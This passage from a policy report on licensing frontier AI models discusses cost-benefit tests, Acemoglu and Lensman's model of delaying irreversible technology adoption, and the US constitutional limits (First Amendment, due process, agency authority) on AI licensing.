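| Twice as many models, the extra ones harmless | $500 million | $400 million |
| Both errors | $150 million | $400 million |

This rule loses more value by missing dangerous models than by including harmless ones, because paperwork costs much less than a disaster. That changes if the rule is a license. If officials wrongly refused one of the harmless models in the third row each year, and that model would have brought $1 billion in benefits, the yearly cost would rise from $400 million to $1.4 billion, nearly three times the rule's benefit.

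The legal test is less strict than this calculation, since a measure fails the balance step only if its burden clearly outweighs its benefit. A court would probably uphold a rule that cost $200 million and brought $150 million in benefits, given how uncertain both figures are. It would be less likely to uphold the rule if the second expert's estimate of a $5 million benefit were the only credible one.

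### Waiting when harm may be permanent

The break-even formula assumes a single choice, with no chance to learn. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) instead ask how fast an economy should adopt a promising technology that may turn out to be disastrous.

In their model, each sector of the economy uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may eventually cause a disaster. If it does, the disaster comes at a random time, and some sectors that have already adopted the technology can't switch back. Their example is the use of language models in secondary schools, which might be impossible to undo even if it became clear that students were learning less. As time passes without a disaster, society becomes more confident that none is coming.

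A sector should adopt the new technology once

αQ_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O / (ρ − g_O) + (δ − α)Q_N / (ρ − g_N)].

The left side is the output gained now. Q_O and Q_N are the quality of the old and new technologies, and α measures how well the new one suits the sector. On the right, μ is the believed probability that a disaster is coming, λ is how quickly it would come, and η is the chance that the sector couldn't switch back to the old technology. The bracket is the lasting loss to a trapped sector, which is the old technology's output plus the amount by which the damage δ exceeds the new technology's output. Both terms are totals over all future years, discounted at the rate ρ. The growth rates of the two technologies are g_O and g_N.

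In a numerical example, Acemoglu and Lensman set the initial probability of a disaster at 20 percent. This is twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because they also want to include lesser harms. They assume that a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years on average to arrive, that half of the adopting sectors can't switch back, and that the damage is one to five times a sector's output. The discount rate is 4 percent, the old technology grows at 2 percent a year, and the two technologies start out equally good.

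| | New technology grows 2.6 percent a year | New technology grows 3.8 percent a year |
|---|---|---|
| First sectors should adopt after | About 18 years | About 9 years |
| All sectors should have adopted after | About 40 years | Almost 60 years |

The first row comes from putting these numbers into the condition above, and Acemoglu and Lensman report the second. The better technology should be adopted earlier in the safest sectors and later in the most dangerous ones. With growth of 3.8 percent, ρ − g_N shrinks from 1.4 percentage points to 0.2, which makes the total loss from permanent damage seven times as large. The damage grows with the technology's abilities, while a short delay gives up little compared with everything the technology will produce later.

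The result about growth holds only if damages are large. If a sector's damage is smaller than the output it gets from the new technology, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner, though still gradually. The model also assumes that society cares only about average outcomes, with no extra aversion to catastrophe. Its most questionable assumption is that society learns about the danger at the same speed regardless of how many sectors use the technology. If people discover harms mainly through use, waiting delays that discovery, and a wider trial may be better, particularly if it can be reversed. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early use might produce knowledge or increase the risk, and they urge caution in interpreting their conclusions.

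In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, unregulated companies adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. A tax on use could correct this if each sector had its own rate, but a single rate might not, because the most harmful uses, such as political disinformation on social media, may be among the most profitable. Where rates by sector aren't practical, the government can do better than not regulating by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date and letting companies in other sectors choose freely. Acemoglu and Lensman see this as support for the EU's approach of regulating high-risk uses more strictly.

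Their model supports deployment rules more directly than a license to train, because it assumes that only sectors using the technology suffer damage. A model that escapes from a laboratory could harm a hospital that never adopted AI, and delaying the hospital's purchase wouldn't prevent that. But the reasoning about irreversibility also applies to publishing weights, which Larkfield almost certainly couldn't take back.

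### What American courts would ask

American law has no single equivalent of the EU's test. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines the limits that the First Amendment, administrative law, due process and equal protection would place on a license. Mark and Scher think a license can survive those limits, but they favor restricting dangerous models, so their view is partly an advocate's. In its note on a retitled version, Mark's *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute calls the analysis a starting point for future work.

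The Supreme Court has never decided whether the First Amendment's protection of speech covers software or the output of language models. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss with each other, but not weights, which only instruct a machine. They think courts would also protect what people write with a model, as the speech of those people, without giving the model any rights.

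If a model's release involves speech, requiring a license is a prior restraint, meaning that the government controls speech before it occurs. Courts almost never allow an outright ban on publication, but they can accept a licensing system that meets four conditions. Several of the proposals from 2023 and 2024 would have trouble meeting them.

| Condition | How it bears on earlier proposals |
|---|---|
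| Clear standards for approval | The 2024 permit bill let judges score an applicant's reputation |
| A prompt decision | The same bill's 60 days would help, while a ten-month review like the FDA's would not |
| Review by a court | The 2024 bill allowed appeals but made its stricter rules hard to overturn |
| The government must justify a refusal | Malgieri and Pasquale would presume a high-risk model unlawful until its developer justified it |

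The last condition is the most awkward for supporters of licensing, because licenses are usually meant to make developers prove that their models are safe. Under this condition, officials could require Larkfield to submit test results, but they would have to show why those results justified refusing a license.

The required justification also depends on what the tests cover. If a license depends on which topics a model can write about, a court may apply strict scrutiny, under which the rule must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. That requirement is fairly close to the EU's necessity step. A content-neutral rule faces only intermediate scrutiny, so it must be substantially related to an important interest but doesn't have to be the least restrictive option. Courts have upheld several controls on software under this standard.

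A test for instructions on making biological weapons might well face strict scrutiny. Mark and Scher think it could survive, citing *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even without proof that the groups were planning an imminent attack. They expect some courts to find the danger of losing control of a model too abstract. They wrote before the breach at Hugging Face, which gives the government a real example of this danger, though it did little damage.

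An agency would also need clear authority from Congress. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required explicit authorization for rules on questions of major economic or political significance, and courts stopped deferring to agencies' readings of their powers in 2024. Mark and Scher conclude that no existing agency could license frontier models under current law. They consider the Defense Production Act, the basis for Biden's 2023 order, too risky to rely on because its purpose is to secure supplies for national defense.

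Ordinary rulemaking is also slow. White House review of a draft rule can take 90 days, public comment 30 to 60, and review of the final rule another 90, a total of seven to eight months, not counting drafting. The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Department only 180 days to write rules for verifiers. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt an AI licensing agency from much of this procedure. The agency could then update its tests faster, but outsiders would lose a chance to point out a badly chosen threshold.

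Due process generally requires notice, a hearing and an impartial decision-maker before the government takes away something a person is entitled to. A court weighs the private interest, the risk of a mistake and the public interest. Mark and Scher recommend that a law define exactly when a developer becomes entitled to its license, and that licenses expire unless renewed. Larkfield would normally get a hearing before losing its license, as drivers do, but courts have let officials act first in emergencies, for example to seize diseased food. Emergency orders like those in the FRONTIER Act would have to rely on the same exception. Even a lawful refusal might require the government to compensate a developer for its lost investment, a question that Mark and Scher leave open.

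Equal protection is less of an obstacle. A company could sue if officials treated it differently from similar companies for no rational reason. The Supreme Court accepted such a claim from a homeowner whose village demanded a 33-foot strip of land for a water connection but asked others for 15 feet. An agency that refuses Larkfield more often than its rivals should therefore record its reasons.

On this analysis, a license for training, publishing weights or selling access could survive a legal challenge if Congress clearly authorized it, the tests targeted specific dangers, and developers had the four protections. A moratorium on development would be much riskier legally, and so would a law that made AI research secret. To keep research secret, the government would have to show that publishing it would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. In 1979 a federal court blocked a magazine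 from printing an article on hydrogen bomb design, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material.

The advocacy group TechFreedom takes a much broader view of the First Amendment. In *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026), it argues that if courts denied protection to the output of language models, the government would have "sweeping power to dictate what they can and cannot say". A license could give officials some of that power even if its stated purpose were safety. Larkfield, with $70 million spent and a model waiting for approval, would have a strong reason to train the model to avoid anything the administration disliked. Mark and Scher concede that safety tests consist mostly of text and that safety training can worsen a model's political biases.

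Scholars who would protect AI output as speech disagree about whose speech it is. Peter Salib's *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, which opposes such protection, cites two of their views. Toni Massaro and Helen Norton take the view that existing law doesn't rule out speech rights for sufficiently complex AI systems, while Madeline Lamo and Ryan Calo take the view that the speech belongs to the programmers. If the speech is the programmers', requiring a license to release a model would restrain the developer's own speech, which makes TechFreedom's objection stronger than if the speech belonged only to users.

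The objection is serious for a license that depends on what a model writes, but weak against an inspection of Larkfield's locks and servers, because the inspector doesn't need to read the model's answers. Replacing a license with a duty to disclose would still raise First Amendment questions. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, warn that state laws forcing AI companies to publish information may also violate the First Amendment, and describe California as an early test case.
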